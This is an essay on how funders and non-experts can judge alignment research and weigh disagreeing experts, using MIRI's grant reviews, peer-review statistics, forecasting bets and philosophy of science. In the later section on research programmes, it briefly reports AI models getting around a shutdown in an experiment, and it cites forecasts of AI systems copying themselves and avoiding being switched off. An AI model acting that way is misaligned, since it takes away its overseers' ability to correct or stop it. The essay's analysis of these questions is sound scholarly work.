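Some of his replies were easy to check. A reviewer had asked why the delay paper didn't use a standard method that gives more weight to whichever forecasters have done best so far. Soares answered that the paper included an example designed to make that method fail. In the example, a single toss of a fair coin determines the answers to a long run of questions. If the coin lands heads, by the end of the run the method gives heavy weight to a forecaster who always says heads, although the next run will depend on a new toss. Readers can work through this example without accepting MIRI's view of AI.

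Other disagreements were harder to resolve by reading the papers. Soares thought that aligning a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be much harder than the advisers expected. He also gave basic research a better chance than they did of changing what kind of advanced AI people build first. A theorem about coherent probabilities doesn't bear on either disagreement, and Soares expected the two to explain most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers'.

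Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected difficulty as a sign of progress in an email that Open Philanthropy saw before the reviews. He expected that the ideas that would eventually make AI safe would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought that hard-looking proofs mostly marked the places where MIRI was still confused. But Open Philanthropy had asked its outside reviewers how hard it would be for somebody else to derive similar results. By Yudkowsky's standard, the answer "a day or two" didn't necessarily show a lack of progress.

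### How much an unimpressed panel should count

MIRI's general prediction was that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed unless they discussed the work with MIRI for much longer than they had time for. If that is true, an unfavourable review is weak evidence against substantial progress. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, can be used to calculate how weak that evidence is.

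Take someone who starts with a 50 percent belief that MIRI has made real progress. Suppose a panel would be impressed 20 percent of the time if it had, and 8 percent of the time if it hadn't. (These numbers are invented. They happen to match two of Soares's predictions, but his didn't depend on whether there had been progress.) If the panel is unimpressed, the probability of real progress becomes

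(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.92) ≈ 0.47.

If the panel is impressed, it becomes

(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.08) ≈ 0.71.

An unimpressed panel hardly changes this person's mind, because it is what they expected either way. An impressed panel would change it a lot.

Critics thought a prediction like MIRI's protects weak work, because a group that had achieved very little could also correctly predict that experts would be unimpressed. They found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing for MIRI, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before and Dewey had spent 100 hours on its agenda. If even Dewey remained unconvinced, they thought, the most likely explanation was that the research wasn't very good.

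The same formula can express their view. If a panel this sympathetic would be impressed by real progress 60 percent of the time, and by work without real progress 10 percent of the time, then an unimpressed panel lowers the 50 percent belief to about 31 percent. The two sides can agree about what the reviewers wrote and still draw different conclusions, because they disagree about how often good work of this kind would impress such reviewers.

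A funder could gather evidence on that number by mixing in some older papers that looked unpromising when they appeared but that everyone now values, and seeing whether reviewers who don't recognise them are impressed. Open Philanthropy didn't try this, but the proof-checking paper provides a hint. MIRI gave it only a 10 percent chance of a good outside verdict, but its reviewer admired it, so at least one outsider could appreciate unusual work without a long conversation. However, that paper belonged to an established field with its own experts, while the coherence and delay papers didn't fit as well into any existing field.

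Some possible reviews would have counted against MIRI's prediction. Soares said he would be very surprised if an adviser felt they understood exactly why MIRI cared about uncertainty in mathematics, understood the coherence paper, and still thought the result had no bearing on the problem. None of the published reviews fits that description. The adviser who doubted the coherence paper suspected they might have misjudged it, and the one who reviewed the delay paper wasn't sure what obstacle MIRI had in mind.

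When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it said that this link to logical induction made it more confident than the reviewers that the two criticised papers were important steps. It acknowledged that its explanations might have been poor, or that the importance of the results might be hard to see from the papers alone.

Soares later took much of the blame for the misunderstandings. Partway through the process, Dewey had written down what he took MIRI's position to be, and Soares found many places where Dewey's understanding was quite different from what Soares had meant. Soares concluded that he should have asked Dewey to restate MIRI's ideas much more often. This precaution takes little effort in any review. ARC's respondent, who misremembered an entrant's proposal, might have found the mistake sooner if the entrant had first confirmed a summary of it.

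### Dewey's estimates

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of the agenda. He estimated about a 20 percent chance that it would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if it reached a high level of maturity while people had done relatively little other alignment research. He thought early advanced systems would probably differ too much from MIRI's formal descriptions for those descriptions to be much use, and he was struck by how few AI researchers supported the work.

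He then took other research into account, especially work on training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that work succeeded, he thought MIRI's theory would add little. This lowered his estimate to around 10 percent, which he considered the relevant figure for funding decisions.

Ten percent was enough for him to want some of the work to continue, because the problem was so important and few other funders were likely to pay for it. He thought MIRI was about the right size for this and was ambivalent about helping it grow. He thought it would be a mistake to give MIRI's views only a 1 percent chance of being closer to the truth than his own, because its staff had thought so well about AI risk in the past.

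Dewey thought MIRI's unfamiliar style explained some of the reviewers' lack of interest, but probably not most of it. Their summaries of the papers were generally thoughtful and seemed accurate, and some reviewers praised the proof-checking paper. He would have expected vaguer and more sweeping criticism from people reacting to style.

Dewey interpreted a similar lack of support differently in philosophy. Few professional philosophers championed MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, but he was fairly sure it was a significant advance and blamed social dynamics and poor communication. His confidence came mostly from talking to the very small number of philosophers he knew who had seriously evaluated the work. But the people he trusted most had examined the rest of MIRI's agenda and remained doubtful. A lack of supporters is much stronger evidence when people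 have looked closely at the work.

### One favourable review

Later that year Open Philanthropy recommended a second grant to MIRI, of $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and was rated outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

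Open Philanthropy said it wouldn't generally make such a large grant for this reason alone, and it was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it now had a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the $1.25 million a year depended on MIRI being able to raise the other half of its budget elsewhere.

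One of MIRI's critics bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI would not be more favourable. He conceded, and the winner asked him to give the money to MIRI. He took the loss as a sign that MIRI was doing better than he had thought, although the bet was about a funder's opinion.

In *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, a philosopher of science objected to how Open Philanthropy had made the decision. When asked for its criteria, Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on the expert's reasoning, but didn't have permission to share that reasoning or the expert's name. The philosopher argued that a panel should judge whether a project has suitable methods and qualified people, and that a single reviewer can't protect as well against personal bias.

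How much one favourable review should count also depends on how many people the funder asked, which isn't in the grant write-up. If the invented numbers from before apply to each reviewer separately, one impressed reviewer raises a 50 percent belief in real progress to 71 percent when nobody else gave an opinion. But if ten reviewers gave independent opinions and exactly one was impressed, the belief falls to about 42 percent. On average, two of the ten would be impressed if there had been real progress and slightly less than one if there hadn't, so one impressed reviewer is closer to what we would expect without progress.

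However, a funder looking for rare, very large successes doesn't need most reviewers to agree. If one excellent researcher sees something the others have missed, a few million dollars may be a reasonable price for finding out whether that researcher is right. Open Philanthropy gave roughly this reasoning for the larger grant, so the grant didn't mean it had reversed its 2016 verdict.

In 2024 MIRI announced in its newsletter that the Agent Foundations team was leaving to continue its work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of research would produce significant results in time. Their pessimism fits the advisers' warning about AI that arrived soon and through deep learning, but it supports the advisers' verdict on progress much less, because a good theory can also come too late to be useful.

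### How often reviewers agree

Open Philanthropy assembled only one panel, so nobody knows whether another would have reached the same verdicts. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested its own reviewing in 2014, when its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, gave a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Their successors repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was much larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the results were consistent with those of 2014. If the conference had run its reviews again, about half the list of accepted papers would have changed.

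At a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions, three quarters of the accepted list would change between two committees that chose papers at random, and none of it would change if they judged identically. A change of one half is therefore only a third of the way from random choice to perfect agreement.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, attributed the inconsistency to subjective opinion, which they estimated accounts for about half of the variation in reviewers' scores. In their simulations, this much subjectivity produced the kind of disagreement they had seen. So the committees needn't have been careless, because two competent reviewers can read a paper properly and still differ about whether it is interesting.

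Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the rejected papers to where they eventually appeared. Rejected papers with higher scores tended to receive more citations, but scores had no correlation with citations among the accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Part of the difference might arise because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Citations are also only a proxy for quality, since people cite papers for being fashionable as well as for being right.

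This is some reason to trust a panel more when it finds a proposal badly flawed than when it ranks several respectable ones. But applying the lesson to alignment without further evidence would be risky. The NeurIPS reviewers were mostly judging work in a field with familiar methods and benchmarks, while Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone qualified to read the proof-checking paper.

### How many reviewers are enough

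Averaging more reviews reduces the effect of any one reviewer's taste. The usual way to calculate the benefit is a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. It starts from the reliability of a single review, *r*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers as reviewers in general see them. The remaining share, 1 − *r*, comes from individual reviewers' opinions and mistakes.

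If *k* reviewers score each paper independently, averaging leaves the common part unchanged and divides the individual part by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

*r*ₖ = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Suppose a single review has a reliability of 0.3. Three reviews together then have a reliability of about 0.56 (0.9/1.6), and eight have about 0.77 (2.4/3.1). Each extra reviewer helps less than the one before, and reaching 0.9 would take 21 reviewers.

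The reliability of a combined verdict depends on how many people review the same paper. Open Philanthropy had eight outside reviewers, but no more than two read any one paper. If a single review has a reliability of 0.3, two reviews together reach only 0.46, while eight would reach 0.77. Counting both advisers as reviewers would bring the total to four and the reliability to 0.63, but the calculation assumes that everyone answered the same question, and they didn't. The verdict on MIRI's overall progress should have been more reliable than the verdict on any one paper because it drew on several papers, but the formula can't be used to calculate by how much.

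The formula also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. Discussion makes independence less likely, though it can improve the reviews in other ways. For example, after talking to the others, the adviser who reviewed the delay paper added a connection to AI safety that they hadn't appreciated before. Open Philanthropy sensibly collected the reviews before holding its day-long meeting. A funder that also keeps the original reviews can see what reviewers thought separately and what changed their minds.

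### Agreement without correctness

Reliability measures only how far reviewers agree. If they all share a mistaken assumption, averaging their judgments does not remove it. The people at MIRI largely agreed about the value of their research, but hardly anyone outside MIRI took that agreement as proof that the research was valuable. The advisers' agreement calls for the same caution, since most of them came from machine learning and may have shared that field's views on what makes good research.

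If the common opinion of all possible reviewers has a correlation of 0.5 with real merit, the correlation between a panel's average score and real merit is 0.5 × √*r*ₖ. Using the reliabilities above, this is about 0.27 for one reviewer, 0.38 for three and 0.44 for eight. It can never exceed 0.5, however many reviewers there are. After the first few reviewers, a funder would gain more from finding people with better judgement, or with different blind spots, than from adding more reviewers like those it already has.

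Two studies from 2025 compared experts' opinions of research ideas with the results of carrying them out. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by an AI system. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on an idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

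The AI's ideas had scored higher than the experts' ideas when reviewers saw only the proposals. After the work was done, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures. The original reviewers had evidently given credit for qualities that the ideas didn't show when tested. But the second judgement also came from reviewers, so the study compares an early opinion with a better-informed one rather than with the ideas' true quality.

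Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a firmer standard, benchmark results, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, human experts chose correctly 48.9 percent of the time, about what chance would give, while a language model trained on the outcomes of earlier comparisons was right 64.4 percent of the time. The task was difficult for the experts because both ideas in a pair had usually been good enough for someone to test and publish. They might do much better at telling a promising idea from a hopeless one.

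Alignment reviews seldom include predictions that can be scored this way. One of MIRI's reviewers came close, writing that the methods and results of the delay paper were unlikely to lead to significant future work. Within months, MIRI had announced logical induction and credited the paper with helping to produce it. Whether that proves the reviewer wrong depends on whether logical induction is significant, and Open Philanthropy's advisers still disagreed with the researcher whose review secured the second grant about that.

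## Deciding which experts to trust from track records, forecasts and bets

Open Philanthropy's advisers and the reviewer behind its second grant disagreed about logical induction, and a reader who can't follow the proofs has to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, described the general problem, in which a novice hears two experts contradict each other and can't become an expert herself. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, third parties' opinions of the two experts' competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their past records.

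### Five kinds of evidence

A novice can't tell whether most of the premises in an expert's argument are true (Goldman calls such premises esoteric), but she can still follow how experts respond to each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Speed and polish are weaker signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too.

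Alignment arguments are often in plain English, which makes them easy to follow but also easy to overrate. Anyone can understand the story of the diamond in the vault, but even ARC doesn't know whether simulating a person would be easier than reporting honestly. Debates are also hard to score. When Christiano asked Soares what an AI would be computing at the moment ELK stopped working, a novice might have counted the lack of a precise answer against Soares, but Wentworth thought that answering might require doing the hardest part of the research.

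Counting experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Let *X* and *Y* mean that two experts believe a claim *H*. Learning this multiplies the odds that *H* is true by

P(*X*, *Y* | *H*) / P(*X*, *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)].

Suppose each expert believes a claim 80 percent of the time when it is true and 40 percent of the time when it is false. The first expert's belief doubles the odds that the claim is true, and a second expert who judged independently doubles them again. But if the second expert copies the first 90 percent of the time whether or not the claim is true, his agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, which leaves them unchanged. Adding more experts who copy the first in the same way would not change the odds either.

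In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. For instance, if followers would have left a leader who was often wrong, their staying is some evidence that he is right. In alignment, many people at MIRI learned from Yudkowsky's writing, so agreement among twenty of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among twenty independent judges would be.

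Credentials have a similar weakness because, as Goldman points out, established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and accepted the claims that those experts consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone understands how to train a neural network, but weaker evidence that they are right about whether the field's usual methods will be enough to align a superhuman system, since that is part of the dispute.

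To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. This kind of evidence is most useful when only one expert has something to gain. But in alignment, AI companies benefit if their models seem safe enough to sell, and safety organisations raise money more easily if the danger seems large. A novice might do better to look for people who argue against their own interests, as Soares and Yudkowsky did when they lost faith in their own institute's research programme.

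Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. An expert who keeps getting such questions right, especially ones with many possible answers, is unlikely to be guessing. Novices can then give some credit to the people she trained or recommends. In alignment, though, the most important claims are about systems that don't exist yet, and a novice who waits to see whether those claims were right may find out too late.

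*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) criticizes even the general approach. It agrees with Goldman that novices shouldn't try to settle the issue themselves, because experts' training gives them a large advantage, but proposes giving up the problem as he framed it.

### Is alignment a cognitive island?

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen asks what happens in fields where only an expert can recognise another expert, which he calls cognitive islands. A cognitive island has no test whose results an outsider can understand, and no link to a field that has one. Particle physics lacks such a test but isn't an island, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works.

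Outsiders can check some alignment work for themselves. A user can see that a chatbot flatters her, and an auditor either finds a planted behaviour or doesn't. Mathematicians who have no opinion about AI can check the proofs about logical induction. These checks mostly help establish whether a result is correct. They help much less with whether it solves its subproblem, or whether the subproblem matters for systems far more capable than today's. On those two questions, outsiders have very little to go on except the opinions of people inside the field.

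Nguyen also describes "cognitive swamps", fields where outsiders can in principle check the experts but find it very hard. He suggests high-end finance before the mortgage crash as an example. Alignment as a whole seems to be one too.

On a cognitive island, people choose their experts using the same judgement that the experts are supposed to correct. Suppose a donor finds it obvious that advanced AI will behave like today's chatbots, only better. She reads several researchers, finds those who share her assumption the most sensible, and asks them to recommend others. After a year she has a dozen advisers who agree with her, and she is much more confident than when she started. A donor who began with the opposite assumption would end up with different advisers. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and a diligent, honest donor can still end up in one.

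He thinks experts can still be useful on islands, because people who already know something about a subject can recognise others who know more. If a colleague keeps raising arguments you hadn't considered, and you keep deciding that she was right, you have a good reason to trust her beyond the cases you have checked. But you are judging her arguments with your own abilities, so this only works if those abilities are already reasonably sound.

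It also won't produce a panel that everyone accepts as judges of the dispute, because people who disagree about the subject will disagree about who the best experts are. They could instead listen to everybody equally, but in computer simulations by Bert Baumgaertner, which Nguyen cites, this policy led people towards the truth only on the assumption that confident people were more often right.

### Weighing experts by questions with known answers

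Analysts can also use track records to give each expert a numerical weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, described a method for this, which he called the classical model, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It has since been used for subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. Along with the questions of interest, experts answer some "seed questions", whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below.

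The three numbers create four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values will fall into them about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. Call these expected shares *p*ᵢ, and call the shares that actually occur over *N* seed questions *s*ᵢ. The mismatch between them is

*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ),

and the calibration score is

*C* = 1 − *F*(2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*)),

where *F* is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. *C* is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

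An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also measures informativeness. For each question, the analyst chooses a range of values that the answer might plausibly take. If *r*ᵢ is the share of that range in bin *i*, the expert's informativeness is

*K* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ),

averaged over the questions. It is higher when the expert's numbers are close together. The expert's weight is *C* × *K*, or zero if *C* is below some cutoff, and the analyst then scales the weights so that they add up to one.

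Suppose Nadia and Viktor answer ten seed questions whose correct answers could lie anywhere from 0 to 100. Nadia is cautious and always says 20, 50 and 80, while Viktor always says 40, 50 and 60.

| | True values in each bin | Calibration *C* | Informativeness *K* | *C* × *K* | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 62% |
| Viktor | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 38% |

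Viktor's answers are about five times as informative, but the truth fell outside his outer numbers four times, when he should have expected one. He still gets a fair amount of weight. If the truth had fallen outside them six times, three times at each end, his calibration score would have dropped to about 0.002 and his share of the weight to about 1 percent.

The arithmetic would work just as well for alignment, but seed questions are hard to find. Researchers could write some about current systems, such as how often a newly released model will ignore a shutdown notice, or what share of planted behaviours an auditing agent will find. Experts who did well would have shown that they understand current systems. But the dispute between Hubinger and Leike is largely about what happens when people can no longer follow a system's work, so the two might get the same score on every question about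 today's models and still disagree.

Skill at answering nearby questions may well carry over to some extent to questions about superhuman systems, but nobody can measure how much without knowing the answers to both.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky, who disagree about how likely people are to muddle through to safe AI, looked for a forecast that would distinguish their views. Yudkowsky suggested several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was happy to bet on rapid growth but found it hard to design a bet that Yudkowsky could win much before the end of the world.

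Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems over two days. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of them.

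In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced that experimental models had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano conceded. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said its model had worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet.

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result should double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. An observer who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky's forecasts two thirds of the weight. Christiano described this as one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a probability of 0.92 and Yudkowsky had given it 0.84, a ratio of about 1.1. One commenter thought doubling was far too much, and would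 have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by more like 1.05. Christiano largely agreed that doubling it was unreasonable as a rule, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question.

One bit was also a lucky outcome for anyone trying to learn from the bet. Even if Yudkowsky's 16 percent was exactly right, the expected gain in his favour was only

0.16 × log₂(0.16/0.08) + 0.84 × log₂(0.84/0.92) ≈ 0.05 bits.

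At that rate, it would take about 67 independent bets, on average, to reach odds of ten to one.

The wording of a bet can affect the result as much as the forecasters' skill does. In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano explained before the 2025 contest how he would judge it. The AI had to exist before the contest, it would get no partial credit, and a company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one. The hardest problem would normally be problem 6, but it would be problem 3 in a year when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That happened in 2024, when Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3, and took much longer than the rules allowed. The AIs that won gold in 2025 failed on problem 6, so Christiano was right about the hardest problem.

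Luck mattered too. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the contest usually has two hard problems but had only one in 2025. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved at the time. If the organisers had replaced one of the five with another very hard problem, the same models would probably have missed gold, and Christiano would have won. Epoch AI still considered it an achievement that the models solved five problems in a single submission without a logical gap.

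Christiano had said in advance that if he lost, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30 to about 50 percent. Both affect how long people have to solve alignment. But he said the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and bore little on deeper questions about intelligence. He first guessed that gold by 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, without any new progress in AI.

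The bet therefore gives some reason to take Yudkowsky more seriously about how fast AI will improve, but almost no reason to prefer his opinion of ELK, or of any other alignment proposal, to Christiano's.

### Scoring forecasts when no answer will arrive

Many of the forecasts that matter most will never resolve in a useful way. For example, nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed scoring each forecaster on how well she predicts another group's forecasts. If she says *f* and the other group's median is *m*, her penalty might be (*f* − *m*)². The two groups can't communicate, and each knows that the other is made up of capable people thinking hard about the same question, so the easiest way to predict the other group's forecasts should be to work out the truth.

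Karger and colleagues tested this method on questions that did resolve, and found that its forecasts were about as accurate as those from people rewarded for being right. They also used it to estimate how many lives different COVID-19 policies would save, a case where nobody can observe what would have happened under policies that governments didn't choose.

The method fails when both groups share an error. Suppose both believe that an alignment technique has a 10 percent chance of failing, but one forecaster has noticed a flaw that makes her think the chance is 40 percent. Her penalty is 0.09 if she reports 40 percent and zero if she reports 10 percent. Unless she expects the other group to notice the flaw too, she gets a better score by keeping quiet about it. In alignment, this would often penalize the people a funder most wants to hear from.

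Predicting a group's opinion is also a different skill from being right. Soares correctly predicted that two of MIRI's papers wouldn't impress the reviewers, but he disagreed with them about the papers' importance.

### Twenty-two people look for a crux

If scores can't identify the better experts, the experts might at least find out why they disagree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary political and economic questions, and 89 experts estimated various risks to humanity. The two groups disagreed sharply about AI. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 with 22 people, half concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned participants were all experts in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

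The participants read background material, debated AI risk and tried to explain one another's views. They then looked for cruxes, in this case questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | about 25% | 20% |
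| Sceptical | about 0.1% | 0.12% |

The debate hardly moved the sceptics and left a gap of roughly 20 percentage points. One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The participants' estimates of how they would respond implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap by about one point, or 5 percent of it.

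A crux can be this weak even if one answer would change somebody's mind a lot. Suppose a sceptic would raise his forecast from 0.1 percent to 2 percent if the evaluators found these abilities, but thinks there is only a 1 in 50 chance that they will. He expects that he will probably learn almost nothing. Large changes also require people to believe that what happens by 2030 reveals a lot about 2100. The institute found that the disagreement had more to do with longer-term expectations and with basic outlook, such as how much evidence people should require before expecting an unprecedented event.

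Reciprocal scoring couldn't have settled the matter either, because a forecaster would have had to say 20 percent to match one group and 0.12 percent to match the other.

The groups' forecasts were much closer for the more distant future. For the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called the sceptics' view one of many thought-provoking conclusions from the institute's work. Some of the dispute is evidently about timing, which still matters a great deal for research because a sceptic who expects the danger in 500 years can reasonably leave alignment to later generations.

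Twenty-two people is a small sample, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed. People may also be bad at predicting how they would respond to future evidence. But the participants had far more time and help than most people who argue about AI, so an ordinary discussion is unlikely to do better.

The study later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). The original report's subtitle referred to the potential and pitfalls of adversarial collaboration, but the journal version's subtitle refers only to its limits.

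The institute also went back to the 2022 tournament in 2025, when some of its shorter-term questions had resolved. One of them was the Olympiad gold, to which the superforecasters had given an average probability of 2.3 percent by 2025 and the experts 8.6 percent. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more badly. The experts, who were more worried about AI, did better on this question, but across the tournament's questions as a whole, participants who had been more accurate in the short term didn't have noticeably different views about long-term risk from those who had been less accurate. A novice who picked the most accurate forecasters would still have had to choose between their views on long-term risk.

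### Judging whole programmes by what they predict

A novice can also look at the record of a research programme instead of the people in it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in the 1970s that a single failed prediction rarely shows that a programme is wrong. Its members refuse to give up a "hard core" of assumptions, and when something goes wrong they adjust a "protective belt" of other assumptions around it. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures after the event.

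Astronomers made the same kind of adjustment twice in the 19th century, when they kept Newton's law and proposed unseen planets to explain why Uranus and Mercury strayed from their predicted paths. In 1846, observers found Neptune where astronomers had calculated it would be. Nobody ever found Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually accounted for that orbit without it.

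The theory that capable AI systems will tend to resist correction deserves some credit for an early prediction. Soares and colleagues argued in 2015 that an agent pursuing almost any goal could have a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Ten years later, three of the models in Schlatter's experiment often got around a shutdown. But clear instructions mostly stopped them, so the results also fit the rival explanation that the models had conflicting orders and tried to finish the task. To earn more credit, the theory's supporters would need to predict something the rival explanation doesn't, such as resistance that grows with capability even when the instructions are clear.

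Hubinger's claim that current models haven't yet posed the hard problems keeps the good audit results of 2025 from counting against the view that alignment is hard. The claim would be suspect if people had first made it to explain those results, but Yudkowsky's 2022 list had already warned that training might work in survivable conditions and then fail in dangerous ones. Still, a prediction that nobody can check until the dangerous conditions arrive hasn't earned much credit yet. Hubinger's forecast about training on long real-world tasks is more useful, because developers can look for signs of power-seeking sooner.

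Sparse autoencoders did worse on this test, because the advantage the Google DeepMind team had predicted for them didn't appear. Their defenders now claim that autoencoders are best at discovering unknown concepts. This would be a progressive change if auditors began using autoencoders to find faults they couldn't find by other means, but that hasn't happened in AuditBench so far.

Lakatos's test is less suited to MIRI's Agent Foundations agenda, which made few predictions about how actual AI systems would behave. Logical induction led to many theorems that its designers hadn't built in, which is a kind of progress, but these theorems are facts about mathematics.

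Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test sets no deadline. A degenerating programme can recover, so its members can always ask for more time. In one of Lakatos's own examples, the chemist William Prout proposed in 1815 that the weights of all atoms are whole-number multiples of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute him for roughly a century, until scientists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37.

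Lakatos accepted that it can be rational to stay with a degenerating programme, as long as its members are honest about its record. He thought journals might refuse to publish their papers and foundations might refuse to fund their work. But his test doesn't specify when a scientist should give up or a foundation should stop paying. In practice, other considerations set the deadline. Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI for only one year, and Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope in Agent Foundations largely because they thought time was running out. Neither had to conclude that the research was wrong. A funder who expects dangerous AI systems within ten years can't give every programme the century that Prout's hypothesis needed, and will probably stop paying for some that would have recovered.

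## Combining several experts and several criteria into one ranking

A funder who can't pay for every programme has to rank them, and no single quality settles the order. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, listed five qualities that scientists want in a theory:

- accuracy: it agrees with existing experiments and observations
- consistency: it fits together internally and with accepted theories in related areas
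- scope: it explains much more than it was first designed to explain
- simplicity: it brings order to facts that would otherwise look unconnected
- fruitfulness: it leads to new phenomena, or to new connections between known ones

Scientists can accept all five criteria and still choose different theories, partly because the criteria are imprecise. Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of the planets' motions, while Ptolemy needed two. But calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about as much work in either system. Whether Copernicus's theory was simpler therefore depends on whether simplicity means fewer circles or less calculation.

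The criteria also conflict. The physics of Copernicus's time explained falling stones by assuming a stationary earth at the centre, so consistency with that physics favoured Ptolemy. Even accuracy alone could favour both sides of a dispute. The oxygen theory of burning accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Kuhn thought chemists could disagree about which success mattered more without either side making a mistake.

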